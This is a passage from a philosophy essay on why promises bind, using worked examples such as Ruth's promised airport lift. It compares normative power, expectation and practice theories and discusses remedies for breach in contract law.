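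Shiffrin's comparison partly withstands this objection. Even if consent is part of the right itself, Daniel still changes what the plumber may do just by speaking to her, so it is not absurd to think that communicating one's will can alter people's duties. But consent does not show that people can give *themselves* duties they cannot then cancel, which is what Ruth supposedly does.

### Reasons that Ruth should not act on

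Raz also gave an influential account of what a promise creates, based on exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, quotes his claim that such reasons are crucial to understanding promises, orders, decisions and normative powers themselves. Molina (2019), in *Is There Value in Keeping a Promise?*, explains that on Raz's view, someone who promises to water your plants acquires a reason to water them and a reason not to act on at least some of the reasons for doing something else, such as the fact that her own plants need the water more.

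Suppose that on Thursday a friend invites Ruth to breakfast by the sea at six the next morning. If she had promised nothing, she could weigh the pleasures of the breakfast against Daniel's need for a lift to the airport. If the promise only added weight to Daniel's side, a lavish enough breakfast would still outweigh that side, as would a modest breakfast plus the saving on petrol. But if the promise gives her an exclusionary reason, she should not act on the attractions of the breakfast at all, however lavish it is, though she may still think about them.

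A promise excludes only some considerations. Ruth may take her child's medical emergency into account, and it is serious enough to justify staying away. Owens describes a less obvious case, adapted here to the lift. Ruth wakes on Friday with a stiff back, which she may take into account but which isn't bad enough to excuse her from driving. The breakfast just around the corner is very attractive, but the promise excludes it. All things considered, she would do better to go to the breakfast. In Owens's view, she would then be justified in breaking her promise but would still wrong Daniel, because she would be acting partly on a reason the promise excludes.

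Owens thus separates what Ruth is obliged to do from what she ought to do given all the reasons, a distinction H. L. A. Hart had drawn in 1955. For Owens, an obligation has three marks: it makes sense to do something simply because one is obliged to, the obligation excludes some competing considerations, and breaching it normally makes guilt and blame appropriate.

Raz's account of exclusion describes the obligation well, but it doesn't show that a normative power created it. Scanlon's Principle F has much the same effect in this case, since a better invitation is not one of the special justifications for breaking one's word. An expectation theorist can accept everything Raz says about exclusion and explain the exclusion by the value of assurance.

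### What Daniel gains besides a forecast

Zhang (2015), in *Promissory Obligation and Its Structure of Justification*, contrasts two ways of justifying the obligation to keep a promise. Hume, Rawls and Scanlon think the obligation protects something, such as a useful practice or an expectation somebody has raised. Raz, Owens and Shiffrin think it makes available something valuable that people could not otherwise have, though they disagree about what that is.

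Raz argues that the power to promise enhances people's control over their own lives. He compares promises with decisions, which open up some options by closing others. For example, someone who keeps reconsidering whether to write a symphony will never finish one. Promises let people close options in a way that others can count on, so that they can cooperate and form relationships of trust and dependence.

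This explains fairly clearly why Ruth might want to be able to promise, but it is harder to say what Daniel gains. In his early work, Raz appealed to the special bonds that promises make possible. Molina objects that even if being able to form such bonds is good, it doesn't follow that keeping each particular promise, whatever its content, is valuable. Raz came to share this doubt. In the abstract of *Is There a Reason to Keep Promises?* (2012), he says it is difficult to explain why there is a reason to do as one promised, because the reason does not depend on what was promised. In the paper, he considers a "bare reasons" account and then abandons it for another.

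As Molina reconstructs his later answer, a promise gives Daniel normative assurance, meaning a right to the lift and the power to waive that right. This gives him an opportunity to become interested in having the lift. Suppose that on Monday Daniel would be just as happy to take the train. On Wednesday he agrees to carry a cello to his niece, and now he needs a car. If Ruth had merely forecast that she would drive, he could have used the forecast to plan for the cello, but she would have been free to change her plans as long as she warned him. Because she promised, the lift remains available to him while he finds out whether he wants it.

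Molina objects that this opportunity can't consist in Daniel's expecting Ruth to come, because Raz wants promises to bind even when the promisee expects nothing. Molina suggests that it might consist in Daniel's authority over whether Ruth may stay at home, but that is Owens's theory, and Raz doubted that people have the interest Owens appeals to.

Owens thinks Daniel gains the authority itself. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he claims that people often have an "authority interest", an interest in having the right to determine what someone else does. They want this right for its own sake, "not just to facilitate prediction or coordination". If Ruth works at the airport and drives there every Friday, Daniel may know that she will be going, but he has no say in whether she does. Once she promises him a lift, it is up to him whether she may stay at home, and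 on Owens's view he can reasonably value this even if it makes the lift no more likely.

People care about who decides things. An adult may resent her parents' choosing her career even if she would have chosen the same one. But she wants authority over her own life, and it is less obvious that Daniel wants authority over Ruth's. He might want it only because it makes the lift more secure, or because he hates asking for favours. To test Owens's claim, we would have to remove these advantages and see whether Daniel still cared about the authority. Raz apparently thought he would not, and Murphy reports having no such interest himself.

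Shiffrin argues that the ability to make binding promises is an integral part of the ability to have special relationships in a morally good way, "under conditions of equal respect". She thinks a satisfactory account should not treat promises between friends or partners as unusual. Other philosophers tend to start with promises between strangers and treat those between intimates as odd cases.

A couple's decision about where to live illustrates what a promisee could gain. Suppose that Anna has a job offer in another city, and Ben gives up his own job to go with her on the understanding that they will return in three years. Ben knows Anna well and rightly predicts that she will want to return. But if she has not promised, their return still depends on what she wants at the time, and he may feel that he had better not annoy her before then. If she has promised, he can insist on returning as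 something she owes him.

Murphy finds this more plausible than the claim that nobody can be autonomous without being able to promise, but he suspects that close relationships need only concern for each other's interests, including the interest in not losing out by relying on each other. Shiffrin could answer that this leaves Anna to decide how much Ben's interests matter. That seems right for Ben, but it is less clear why the same power should cover Ruth and Daniel, who are only neighbours, or two strangers who will never meet again. Shiffrin replies that people use the same power whenever they bind themselves by communicating, including when they deliberately invite someone to rely on them. If so, they cannot have it only in intimate relationships.

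The source of the power also affects what people can promise. Grotius thought that promisors give up some of their own liberty, so they cannot bind themselves to do something wrong in itself, because they were never at liberty to do it. Owens is now inclined to think that our other duties do not in themselves limit what we can bind ourselves to do. A parent's promise to have lunch with someone may conflict with the duty to collect a child from school, and on this view the parent can be bound by both. Zhang argues that promises to do something impermissible raise a dilemma that none of the three power theories can resolve.

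### Whether the value of a power shows that it exists

Liberman describes an argument common to these theories, which is that we must be able to bind ourselves by promising because an important feature of our moral lives depends on it. Donald Regan objected in 1989 that this amounts to saying "It would be a good thing if X, therefore X". The same reasoning would show that Ruth never needs any sleep, because it would be a good thing if she didn't.

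Murphy develops the objection through a comparison with legal powers. A dean can suspend students for protesting in the library if the university's rules give her that power, even if it would be better for a committee to have it. We find out which legal powers exist by looking at the rules. In law, Raz uses value only to identify which of the legal effects people produce count as exercises of a power. But where there are no rules, he treats the value of a power as sufficient for its existence, and Murphy finds no argument for this step.

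Raz answered Regan with the example of charity. He argued that if people had a duty to give, they would give, and since it is good for people to give, we may conclude, other things being equal, that they have the duty. Murphy replies that people give when they *believe* they have a duty, which they can believe whether or not it is true, so the existence of the duty does not make anyone give. Even if everyone recognised and performed all their duties, it would follow only that the duty would be good to have.

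Murphy thinks Raz is reasoning like a legislator. A parliament can ask what would happen if everyone followed a proposed rule because it can then enforce the rule, but a moral philosopher doesn't put a rule into effect by finding that everyone would benefit from it. Murphy thinks the power to promise looks valuable only from the legislator's point of view, and he uses two farmers to show this. On Sunday, Kurt and Bert agree that Kurt will help Bert on Monday and Bert will help Kurt on Tuesday. Later that day, Kurt's nephew offers to help him on Tuesday, so Kurt no longer needs Bert and calls off the deal. Bert has not had a chance to make other arrangements and is no worse off than he was on Sunday morning. If we consider only the two of them, Murphy sees no sense in which it is desirable for both that Kurt still has to help.

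This example is less damaging than it looks, because Murphy judges the value of being bound after Kurt has had his good news, when Kurt would like to be free. The ability to bind oneself was supposed to be useful earlier, when each farmer wanted something firmer from the other than a statement of his current plans. Owens would add that Bert acquired authority over what Kurt did on Monday and that Kurt has ignored it. But these replies only make the power look more valuable to the two farmers, and Regan objected that its value doesn't show that they have it.

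A better reply gives an example of moral reasoning that does seem to infer that something is true because it would be good if it were. Thomas Nagel, building on work by Frances Kamm, considers the right not to be killed even to prevent more killings. People with this right are in a sense inviolable, and it is intrinsically better for them to have that status. Nagel admits that nobody could prove there is an afterlife by showing that it would be better if there were one, but he suggests that such reasoning may be legitimate in ethics. Daniele Bruno defends normative powers along similar lines. People can wrong us by violating our autonomy without setting back any other interest of ours, and Bruno concludes that only the value of having rights of autonomy can explain this.

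Murphy suspects that when Kamm and Nagel judge it better for people to be inviolable, they are already judging that people have that moral status. If he is right, power theorists should argue that being able to promise is part of the status people actually have. This is close to what Gary Watson says about autonomous persons, and to Shiffrin's argument from consent. Someone with complete control over her own body who could never let a doctor or a lover touch her would have a very impoverished kind of autonomy. Shiffrin thinks the same is true, though less obviously, of someone who could never bind herself to anyone. Murphy replies that we can easily imagine creatures who make free choices and give consent but cannot constrain their future selves. They would be worse off than we are, but people with less money are also worse off, and we do not say that they lack the status of autonomous agents.

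Shiffrin also considers the objection that her argument shows only that people have a duty to create a convention of promising. She does not accept it, but she points out that anyone who raises it has already conceded a good deal. Practice theorists usually describe the convention as morally optional, and it is not optional if people owe it to one another to establish it.

Murphy's own view also has a drawback. He holds that promisors have a moral duty to compensate people who reasonably rely on them, and that otherwise promises matter morally only because the practice has social value. He accepts that promissory obligation is therefore not really owed to the promisee. He thinks it seems to be because promisees usually do rely on promises, and because of the rules of the practice itself. On this view, if Hedda gossips, she breaks a rule under which she owes Harold her silence, but she does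 not morally wrong him in particular. Many people will be more confident that she does wrong him than they are in any principle about how to argue for the existence of powers.

### Wrongs that harm nobody

Normative power accounts also seem to allow what Owens calls bare wrongings, acts that wrong someone without harming any of their interests. Suppose Ruth stays in bed on Friday because she is comfortable. Unknown to her, Daniel's brother turns up at a quarter to six and takes him to the airport in a better car. Daniel had not given anything up for Ruth's lift. He is so pleased to see his brother that he forgets about her, and he never finds out that she did not come.

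Ruth still seems to have treated Daniel badly, since he had not released her and only luck kept him from being left on the pavement. But critics can ask what he has to complain about when he is no worse off. If obligations exist to protect people's interests, an obligation that Ruth can breach without affecting any of Daniel's interests seems to serve no purpose.

Daniel's authority interest is an interest in *having* the right to decide, and he kept that right even though Ruth disregarded it. The authority interest can therefore explain why it is good that promises create obligations, but it does not identify anything Daniel loses when Ruth breaks her promise. Owens accepts this and holds that bare wrongings are possible.

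Accepting it makes it harder to say why Ruth has a reason to get up. Murphy reports that Owens separates obligations from reasons. For Owens, if it would be good for people to have an obligation, we can infer that they have it, but not that they have any reason to do what it requires. In his 2016 paper, Owens leaves open whether a promise always supplies a reason. He claims only that it makes sense for Ruth to drive Daniel because she promised, even if she can see nothing else to be said for it. This lets Owens avoid inventing a benefit for Daniel. But Raz, and most people who make promises, want to say that Ruth has a reason to get out of bed. Murphy sets Owens's theory aside because moral powers often do change what people ought to do.

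One could also deny that there are any bare wrongings in promising. Perhaps a promise binds only if it has a point, meaning some reason to do the act besides having promised it. The point of Ruth's promise was to get Daniel to the airport, and that point vanished when his brother arrived. If her obligation vanished too, she did not wrong him by staying in bed, though she showed that she was willing to wrong him. This description is not unreasonable, but it implies that Ruth's promise can stop binding her without Daniel saying anything. It would also need careful limits to keep her from deciding for herself when her promises had lost their point.

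### An act that obliges because it is meant to

The bootstrapping objection is Hume's puzzle applied to power accounts. If Ruth asked why she had to drive Daniel and we replied "because you intended to obligate yourself", she might reasonably say that intending something to be so does not usually make it so.

Some philosophers think no further explanation is available. W. D. Ross took it to be self-evident that, other things being equal, we ought to keep our promises, and Adolf Reinach held that a promise by its very nature creates a claim and an obligation. They may be right, but their answer will not help anyone who shares Hume's puzzlement.

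Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, offers a less mysterious picture. Ruth has an ordinary, natural power to speak. In the right context, her successfully making a promise partly *constitutes* her obligation to drive Daniel, so we don't have to imagine that her words cause an obligation to appear. On one version, there is a background conditional norm, which we can suppose is that if someone communicates the intention of hereby binding herself to do something, she must do it. This norm applied to Ruth before she met Daniel, and making the promise satisfied its condition. As Molina points out, on expectation and practice accounts, too, a promise triggers reasons that people already had in conditional form.

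With the conditional norm, promising no longer looks like magic, but we still need to explain why the norm is true. If the only explanation is that its truth would be valuable, Regan's objection returns. According to the abstract in the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*, Tadros rejects both simple and complex attempts to justify normative powers by their usefulness. Chang thinks practices, interests and values all fail to explain these powers, and looks for a metaphysical explanation instead.

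Lewinsohn (2024), in *The 'natural unintelligibility' of normative powers*, raises a different difficulty, which would remain even if the conditional norm were true. He argues that without a convention, a rational and informed person could not even make a promise of the kind Raz describes. His main premise is roughly that someone does one thing in order to bring about another only if she believes that doing the first might at least partly account for the second. For example, someone who knows that whistling has no effect on the weather cannot whistle in order to make it rain, though she can whistle and hope for rain.

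The premise creates a problem for Ruth if she lives somewhere with no convention of promising. Suppose she wants to bind herself by making a certain sound. The sound has no moral significance of its own, so on Raz's definition it could help to bind her only by communicating her intention to bind herself by making it. But she can't have that intention unless she already believes that the sound might help to bind her, so the intention and the belief would each have to come before the other. A convention removes the problem, because Ruth then knows that the words "I promise" count as binding her under a rule that others already accept.

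This resembles the circularity objection to Scanlon, in which Daniel's confidence and Ruth's obligation each seemed to need the other, and a power theorist could try the replies that van Roojen gives on Scanlon's behalf. She could also accept Lewinsohn's conclusion. It implies that people need a convention to make promises, just as they need an alphabet to write letters, but not that they must keep their promises out of fairness to those who maintain the convention. Lewinsohn allows that some conventional powers may have the moral effects people attribute to them and others may not. But a theorist who accepts the conclusion must give up Raz's claim that conventions merely make promising easier.

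Ulrike Heuer treats bootstrapping and bare wrongings as central problems for any theory of promising. She thinks expectation and practice accounts can solve both but run into numerous other problems. She says only that the normative power account *perhaps* stands a chance of solving both and of explaining promissory obligation successfully. Her caution seems right. The account gives the expected verdicts about Pal, Harold and Jacob because it ties the obligation to the promise and nothing else. For the same reason, it offers little explanation of why a promise should create an obligation.

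### Obligations that come first without a moral power

In three other theories, the obligation also comes before any prediction that the promisor will perform, but these theories are meant to explain more fully where it comes from.

Margaret Gilbert starts with shared activities, such as going for a walk together. Each walker has openly expressed a readiness to be committed with the other, and this creates a joint commitment that neither can cancel alone. If one strides off without a word, the other is entitled to object, and needn't have suffered a loss or show that anyone has broken a moral rule. For Gilbert, a promise is a joint commitment to uphold a decision that the promisor will do something. Ruth and Daniel jointly commit themselves to the decision that she will drive him, so she fails him in particular by staying in bed.

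Gilbert rejects the assumption that every promissory obligation must rest on a moral principle, along with Hume's claim that nobody can will an obligation into existence. In her sense of "obligation", even a promise made under threat can create one, although it may be a promise that nobody morally ought to keep. This avoids Regan's objection, since Gilbert does not argue from the value of anything. This also makes her conclusion weaker than many people want, because it leaves open whether Ruth has a moral reason to come.

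Critics object that Gilbert makes promising too much of a joint effort. The promise, they say, is Ruth's alone. She promised to drive Daniel, which is not obviously the same as upholding a decision the two of them made. If neither party to a joint commitment can cancel it alone, Gilbert also has to explain why Daniel can release Ruth even if she would like to drive him.

Liberman traces the obligation to the resolution that a promise expresses, on the principle that a public statement brings with it the commitments of the mental state it expresses. Similarly, if Ruth asserts that the 5.40 bus is running, she takes on the commitments of someone who believes it, even if she is lying, and listeners can fairly criticise her if she then acts as though there were no bus. The principle also correctly implies that Hume's man is bound when he says "I promise" while secretly not intending to be.

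A resolution may not commit someone for as long as a promise does. Ruth may resolve to run every Friday and then, after thinking it over calmly, decide that she would prefer to swim. She has then replaced her resolution rather than broken it. But she could not end a promise just by reconsidering it. So Liberman must either show that publicly expressing a resolution commits Ruth to more than the resolution itself would, or give an account of resolutions on which they are much harder to revise than most of the ones people make.

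Passi stays closer to Scanlon, since he explains the obligation by Daniel's belief that Ruth would wrong him if she stayed in bed without his consent. He thinks of her assurance as a gift that promises Daniel the opportunity to take an interest in the lift. If she stays in bed, she deprives him of an opportunity she had convinced him he had. Raz describes the promisee's gain in nearly the same terms, but for Raz the promise itself gives Daniel the right to the lift. Passi does not think a declaration can give him that right.

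The two theories differ over people with unusual beliefs about morality. Suppose philosophy has convinced Daniel that breaking a promise never wrongs anyone. Ruth promises him a lift, and he accepts. On a power account, she is bound like any other promisor, but on Passi's account it seems that she isn't, because she has not led him to believe that failing to give him the lift would wrong him. Passi could answer that Daniel does believe this whenever he is not doing philosophy, which is probably true of most such people.

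Passi's account also faces a version of the circularity objection, and Scanlon's reply to it does not help Passi. Scanlon could point to Ruth's sincere intention to come as independent evidence that she would turn up, but that intention is not evidence that she would wrong Daniel by staying at home.

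## What the disagreement changes about release, weight and remedy

People who disagree about why promises bind mostly agree that Ruth should get up on Friday. Their theories matter more when she wants to get out of the promise, when something else competes with it, or when she has already broken it.

### Consent and notice

Suppose Daniel tells Ruth on Thursday that she needn't come, because he has decided to take the train. Knowing her, he still expects to find her outside at six. If she stays in bed, she won't do what he expected, but she won't break her promise. If she had rung on Wednesday to cancel, he would have stopped expecting her to come, but she would still have owed him the lift.

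A duty simply not to disappoint people's predictions gives the wrong answer in both cases. Principle F gives the right answer in both because it has two consent clauses, in the expectation that the promisor raises and in the duty that follows. Once Daniel has said he will take the train, the expectation Ruth gave him is met whether or not she appears. F does not protect his hunch that she will come anyway, because she did not give it to him. A call on Wednesday changes what Daniel believes, but it is not his consent, so her duty remains.

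Scanlon has a good reason for including these clauses. Assurance matters to Daniel because he wants the lift. If F still required Ruth to drive him after he had stopped wanting it, F would burden her for nobody's benefit, and she could reasonably reject it. That explains why promisees should be able to release promisors, but it explains less well why the release depends on what Daniel says. If he privately decides to take the train and forgets to tell her, she must still come. If he badly wants the lift but lets her off because she sounds tired, she may stay in bed.

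An expectation theorist who relies on F therefore accepts that Daniel can change what Ruth must do just by communicating a decision. Hume found it mysterious that words could create an obligation, and it isn't obvious why cancelling one with words should be any easier to explain. The theorist can fairly reply that everyone needs some account of consent, since Daniel does much the same thing when he lets a plumber into his flat. But the theorist can then no longer object to normative power accounts merely because, on those accounts, people can alter obligations by speaking.

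Release fits most naturally into those accounts. In a 1955 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, H. L. A. Hart describes the promisee as having "temporary authority or sovereignty in relation to some specific matter over the other's will". If Daniel has authority over whether Ruth may stay at home, releasing her is one way of using it, and his predictions are irrelevant. Ruth cannot end his authority by announcing that she will ignore it.

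On a practice account, the rules of promising can include a rule of release. Rawls's central rule has excusing conditions, and the promisee's consent could be one of them. If so, Ruth takes no unfair advantage of other promise-keepers when she accepts Daniel's release, because the practice they uphold allows it. But a practice could instead let promisors withdraw within a day, or let only a village elder cancel a promise. Someone who thinks release by the promisee is essential to promising will want a deeper explanation than that our rules happen to provide for it.

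The theories differ on how Ruth should make her call. If she says "I can't do Friday" and Daniel replies "All right, I'll get a taxi", he may have released her, or he may just have accepted that she isn't coming. She doesn't need to know which if her only duty is to keep his predictions accurate, but on the other views she does, and she should have asked whether he minded.

### When a promise loses its point

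A promisor may also stop being bound without anyone releasing her. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, develop the idea that a promise binds only if it has a point. This point must be an independent reason to act for the promisee's sake, and the promisor must communicate it, though she usually does so implicitly. In one example, Leo promises his model of HMS Beagle to Karen because she collects wooden ships. Karen then loses all interest in them, sells her collection and says she still wants the Beagle, as kindling. Riedener and Schwind think Leo may keep it, because the point of his promise was to contribute to her hobby.

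Riedener and Schwind make the promisee's reasonable view decisive on whether a promise has lost its point, so that promisors cannot settle the question for themselves. For example, Rose and Sam are devout Christians when Rose promises to help baptise Sam's daughter for the good of the child's soul. Rose then reads Ludwig Feuerbach's critique of Christianity and becomes an atheist. She still owes Sam her help if he could know Feuerbach's arguments and reasonably keep believing that baptism would benefit the child.

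They treat substitutes similarly. Eve promises Joel that she will wear her red jacket so that he can spot her at a rally. If she would rather wear an equally conspicuous yellow coat, she need only tell him in time, but only because he has no reasonable ground for preferring red. Alice promises to meet Brandon at a pub because he has had a bad week. She may not send him a set of Led Zeppelin records instead without his permission, even if they would cheer him up as much, because he could reasonably prefer her company.

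The verdict about Leo depends on his promise being a gift. If Karen had given him a rare stamp in exchange for the Beagle, most people would probably say she could burn the Beagle if she liked. Riedener and Schwind could reply that the point of such a promise is to give Karen what she bargained for. That seems right, but it means that commercial promises will often have no further point.

### What makes one promise weightier than another

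The weight of a promise could depend on how confident the promisee is that it will be kept, how much he has relied on it, how much he stands to lose, or what the promisor undertook. It probably doesn't depend on confidence, because Ruth seems to owe a sceptical neighbour no less than a trusting one. The same point counted against van Roojen's gradual version of F.

Reliance matters more, but mostly when a promise has prompted it. The legal scholar Craswell (1989), in *Contract Law, Default Rules, and the Philosophy of Promising*, imagines a stranger who has run up debts because he believes you are about to give him $50,000. His debts give you at most a slight reason to pay. If you had promised him the money, the same debts would make it much worse to let him down.

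A promise's weight depends partly on what the promisee stands to lose. Riedener and Schwind compare promising to look after someone's horse while she is on holiday with promising to look after her thyme. They also describe a violinist, Grace, who has promised her neighbour Harper not to play on Sundays. Grace's obligation weakens as Harper gradually goes deaf.

They explain this by saying that a promise multiplies the strength of a reason the promisor already has and also excludes some competing reasons. Suppose the reason to care for the thyme has a strength of 1, the reason to care for the horse has a strength of 20, and promising triples both. The promise then adds 2 to the first and 40 to the second. If a promise always added the same amount, and we chose 2 because the thyme matters so little, the reason to care for the horse would rise only from 20 to 22. Riedener and Schwind argue that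 no fixed amount could fit both a casual promise to pass on somebody's regards and a promise to an imprisoned friend to look after her daughter.

This is a good argument against the view that a promise adds a fixed amount of weight. But a promise might instead add a new reason whose weight depends on what is at stake, or on how seriously both people took the undertaking. Riedener and Schwind themselves allow that a solemn promise may bind somewhat more strongly than a casual one. Their examples therefore don't show that promises multiply reasons. The multiplication view does have a distinctive consequence when there is no prior reason to multiply. Suppose Yuri promises Zora that he will count the blades of grass in his garden, and both know that there is no reason to do it. On the multiplication view, he acquires no obligation, whereas Owens's theory allows that he could acquire one.

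Stakes add to a promise's weight only if they belong to what the promisor undertook to serve. Georgia promises to help Timothy with logic so that he can pass his course. If he later risks having to leave university, her obligation becomes weightier. If a terrorist threatens to kill him unless he solves a difficult logic problem, she has an overwhelming reason to help, but Riedener and Schwind deny that her *promise* has become overwhelmingly weighty. The promisor's will also has only limited influence on the weight, since nobody can make a promise to water some thyme extremely weighty by declaring it so.

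Scanlon can explain these differences more easily than a practice theorist can. He can say that people have more reason to want assurance about a horse than about thyme, so a promisor needs a better justification for neglecting the horse. F states no such scale, but its rationale supports one. For a practice theorist, someone who breaks a promise about thyme seems to exploit the trust of other promise-keepers just as much as someone who breaks a promise about a horse, so the difference would have to come from the rules about excuses. In a passage that Craswell quotes, Rawls allows promisors to plead that keeping their word would have had extremely severe consequences, but not that breaking it was best on the whole. The rules could accept less severe consequences as an excuse when the promise was trivial.

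On Raz's view, the reason to keep a promise does not depend on what was promised, so a power theorist who follows him has to explain the difference by something other than the act of promising. Riedener and Schwind recommend a more limited power, which lets people strengthen and protect reasons they already have but not create obligations from nothing. They think their account can be combined with an expectation or a practice account.

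### What the promisor owes after a breach

Someone who breaks a promise may owe more than an apology. Nathan promises his children not to smoke, then smokes a few cigarettes at a party. He must apologise and not smoke again. Melody promises her wife Lynn to be faithful, then has a long affair that destroys their relationship. She owes Lynn an apology and perhaps some reparation, but not celibacy after they separate. Riedener and Schwind explain the difference by whether keeping the promise after the breach would still serve its point. Nathan's lungs still benefit if he stops now, whereas nothing Melody does can restore the trust her fidelity was meant to support.

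They connect this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's continuity thesis, which holds that a duty arising after a breach serves the reasons for the original duty as far as it still can. If Ruth wakes at twenty past six and Daniel is still on the pavement with time to catch his flight, she must drive him now. If he is already at the airport, she shouldn't drive there without him, though she may owe him the cost of his taxi. The same thinking applies when the promisor is not at fault. Suppose Norah has promised to return Oscar's book by Saturday, but someone takes it from her room and brings it back on Sunday. Norah must then give it to Oscar that day.

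Nathan's continuing duty is hard to explain if promises bind only because of the predictions they create. His children may have heard about the party and concluded that he will never give up smoking, in which case another cigarette would not disappoint them. Scanlon can explain the duty more easily, although his Principle F as written requires Nathan to abstain altogether, which he can no longer do. The value of assurance lies mainly in getting what one wanted to be assured of, and the children still want Nathan to be healthy.

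### A broken contract in numbers

Contract law has to turn duties like these into sums of money. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 100 for goods that are worth 130 to her. She spends 10 on preparations she needs in order to use them, and then the seller refuses to deliver. She has paid him nothing, her preparations are useless, and she cannot get the goods elsewhere.

Fuller and Perdue (1936), in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, distinguish three aims a court might have. It might take back what the seller has gained at the buyer's expense (restitution), return the buyer to her position before the promise (reliance), or put her where she would have been if the seller had performed (expectation). The right-hand column of the table shows the figures if she had paid the full price in advance.

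| Measure | Aim | Buyer has not paid | Buyer has paid 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Take back the seller's gain | 0 | 100 |
| Reliance | Undo her losses from relying on him | 10 | 110 |
| Expectation | Give her what delivery would have given her | 30 | 130 |

The buyer has not yet paid. Delivery would have left her 20 better off, with goods worth 130 after spending 110. She is now 10 worse off, so she needs 30 to make up the difference. Adding the wasted 10 to that 30 would count it twice, because she would have spent it even if the seller had delivered. Open Casebook's *Remedies*, a legal teaching text, confirms that the relevant value is what the contract is worth to this particular party, not to a reasonable third person.

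A court bases expectation damages on what the seller promised and what his performance would have been worth, although the name suggests compensation for a disappointed belief. If the buyer had been certain that the seller would default, her damages would still be 30. If she had imagined that the goods would be worth 200 to her, when they would have been worth 130, she still could not claim the extra 70. The name is therefore no evidence for the expectation account, and a normative power theorist could use the same measure.

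### Why a court might pay for more than the buyer lost

Lon Fuller and William Perdue thought it strange to call the payment of 30 compensation, since it gives the buyer something she never had. She seems to have lost the profit only if we have already decided that she should have had it. They thought restitution had the strongest claim to a court's help, reliance the next strongest and expectation the weakest. To rank restitution above reliance, they borrowed an argument from Aristotle. If the seller keeps one unit of the buyer's money, the gap between them grows by two units, but if she wastes one unit by relying on him, it grows by only one.

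A philosopher who thinks that promises transfer rights can reply that the buyer did have something, a right to the goods, which the seller has withheld. *The Expectation and Reliance Interests in Contract Theory*, a reply to Fuller and Perdue, reads them as alleging a contradiction at the core of the law's analysis of damages. For someone who accepts such rights, there is no contradiction. Fuller and Perdue would say that this only repeats the judgement they wanted a reason for.

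Fuller and Perdue consider several possible reasons for protecting the buyer's expectation. She may resent losing something she had come to regard as hers, but the law leaves many promises unenforced, and it does not choose which to enforce by how much resentment a breach causes. Lawyers who regard a contract as private legislation might say that the court is carrying out the parties' will. However, Fuller and Perdue point out that the parties usually say nothing about what should happen after a breach, so their contract resembles a statute without a penalty clause. An economic explanation is that people in a society that runs on credit treat a promise of future goods as present property. This is more promising, but it risks being circular, because the promise may have its present value only because courts enforce it.

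Fuller and Perdue's own answer combines the economic explanation with the difficulty of proving reliance. The buyer's receipts show that she spent 10, but she may also have turned down another seller who offered the same goods at 102 and has since sold out. Without the promise she would have bought from him and been 18 better off. She is now 10 worse off, so relying on the promise has cost her 28, nearly the full expectation measure. If the other seller had also asked 100, the two measures would have been identical. Fuller and Perdue compare this to doctors who charge the full fee for a missed appointment. The doctor has probably lost the chance to see another patient, so the charge can compensate for reliance even though it looks like a claim to the promised fee.

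Expectation damages also discourage breach. Fuller and Perdue compare them to a fine for driving through a red light when no other car is in sight, which helps prevent collisions even though the driver hasn't caused one. Finally, a business that knows it won't have to prove every expense and missed opportunity will be more willing to act on its agreements. Fuller and Perdue accept that courts normally award the value of the expectation, and they justify this largely by the need to protect and encourage reliance. Their position differs from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, according to which the article shows that the damages courts award are best understood as proportional to the harm done by reliance.

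Fuller and Perdue's justification for expectation damages weakens outside business. They quote a discussion at the American Law Institute in which the contracts scholar Samuel Williston considers an uncle who promises his nephew Johnny $1,000 for a car. Johnny buys one for $500. Asked whether the uncle would owe $500 or $1,000, Williston answers $1,000, provided that Johnny has acted as his uncle expected. "Either the promise is binding or it is not", he says, and if it is binding, the law has to enforce it as the uncle made it. Fuller and Perdue reply that most of their reasons do not apply to Johnny. He has already proved what he spent, he passed up no similar contract, and the economy does not depend on such gifts.

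### Whether a theory of promising can choose the remedy

Williston infers the remedy from the promise's binding force. Craswell argues that many philosophical theories cannot support this inference. He separates the question of why people must keep their promises from the question of what they have committed to, including what follows if they fail. A society could have one kind of promise that requires performance whatever happens, another that requires the promisor to perform or pay the value of performance, and a third that requires her to perform or compensate the promisee for his losses. If a theory explains why people must keep promises of every kind, a court cannot use it to determine which kind the seller made.

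On one view, breaking a promise is wrong because it makes one's earlier statement false. If the seller's words meant "I will deliver, or else cover your wasted expenses", he makes them true by paying 10. If they meant "I will deliver, or else pay what delivery would have been worth to you", he must pay 30. Because the duty to make one's statements true supports either payment, a court has to interpret the seller's words by some other standard, such as what people in his trade normally understand or which rule is most efficient.

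Craswell's main target is Charles Fried, who argued in *Contract as Promise* (1981) that respect for individual autonomy explains why promises bind, and that a promisor who fails to perform should hand over the equivalent of performance. Craswell agrees that people need to be able to make a course of action non-optional for themselves. But having to pay any of 10, 30 or 300 makes delivery non-optional to some degree, and if the parties may write a different remedy into their contract, any default rule leaves them free. Fried also attacks the theory that promises bind only because promisees rely on them, and treats this as an argument against reliance damages. Craswell points out that this doesn't follow, because someone can hold that promises bind without any reliance and still think that 10 is the best award when the contract doesn't specify a remedy.

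The argument does not apply to every theory. Craswell allows that those who justify promises by economic efficiency can also use efficiency to choose a remedy. He also suggests that Raz, who emphasises the special relationships that promises create, might have reason to favour larger awards if relationships that are harder to leave are more valuable.

A critic could object that Craswell makes breaking a promise look too much like choosing an option. A seller who said only "I will deliver" and then pays 30 because he has found a richer customer has still broken his word. Craswell concedes that most promisors have only performance in mind, and denies only that a duty of truthfulness or respect for autonomy requires courts to interpret their promises that way. Riedener and Schwind's continuity thesis gives more guidance about what the seller should do next. If the buyer wanted the goods for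 resale, 30 in cash may serve the point of his promise as well as late delivery would, but if she wanted them for her own use, late delivery may serve it better. Their account can be combined with each of the main explanations of why promises bind, so this guidance does not come from any of them.

The same is true of Daniel's last-minute taxi, which cost him £60 when he would otherwise have paid £40. An expectation theorist could require Ruth to pay the full £60, to discourage people from giving assurances lightly. A normative power theorist could require only £20, arguing that neighbours who promise each other lifts normally undertake to turn up or to cover any extra expense.

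## Experiments on why people keep promises

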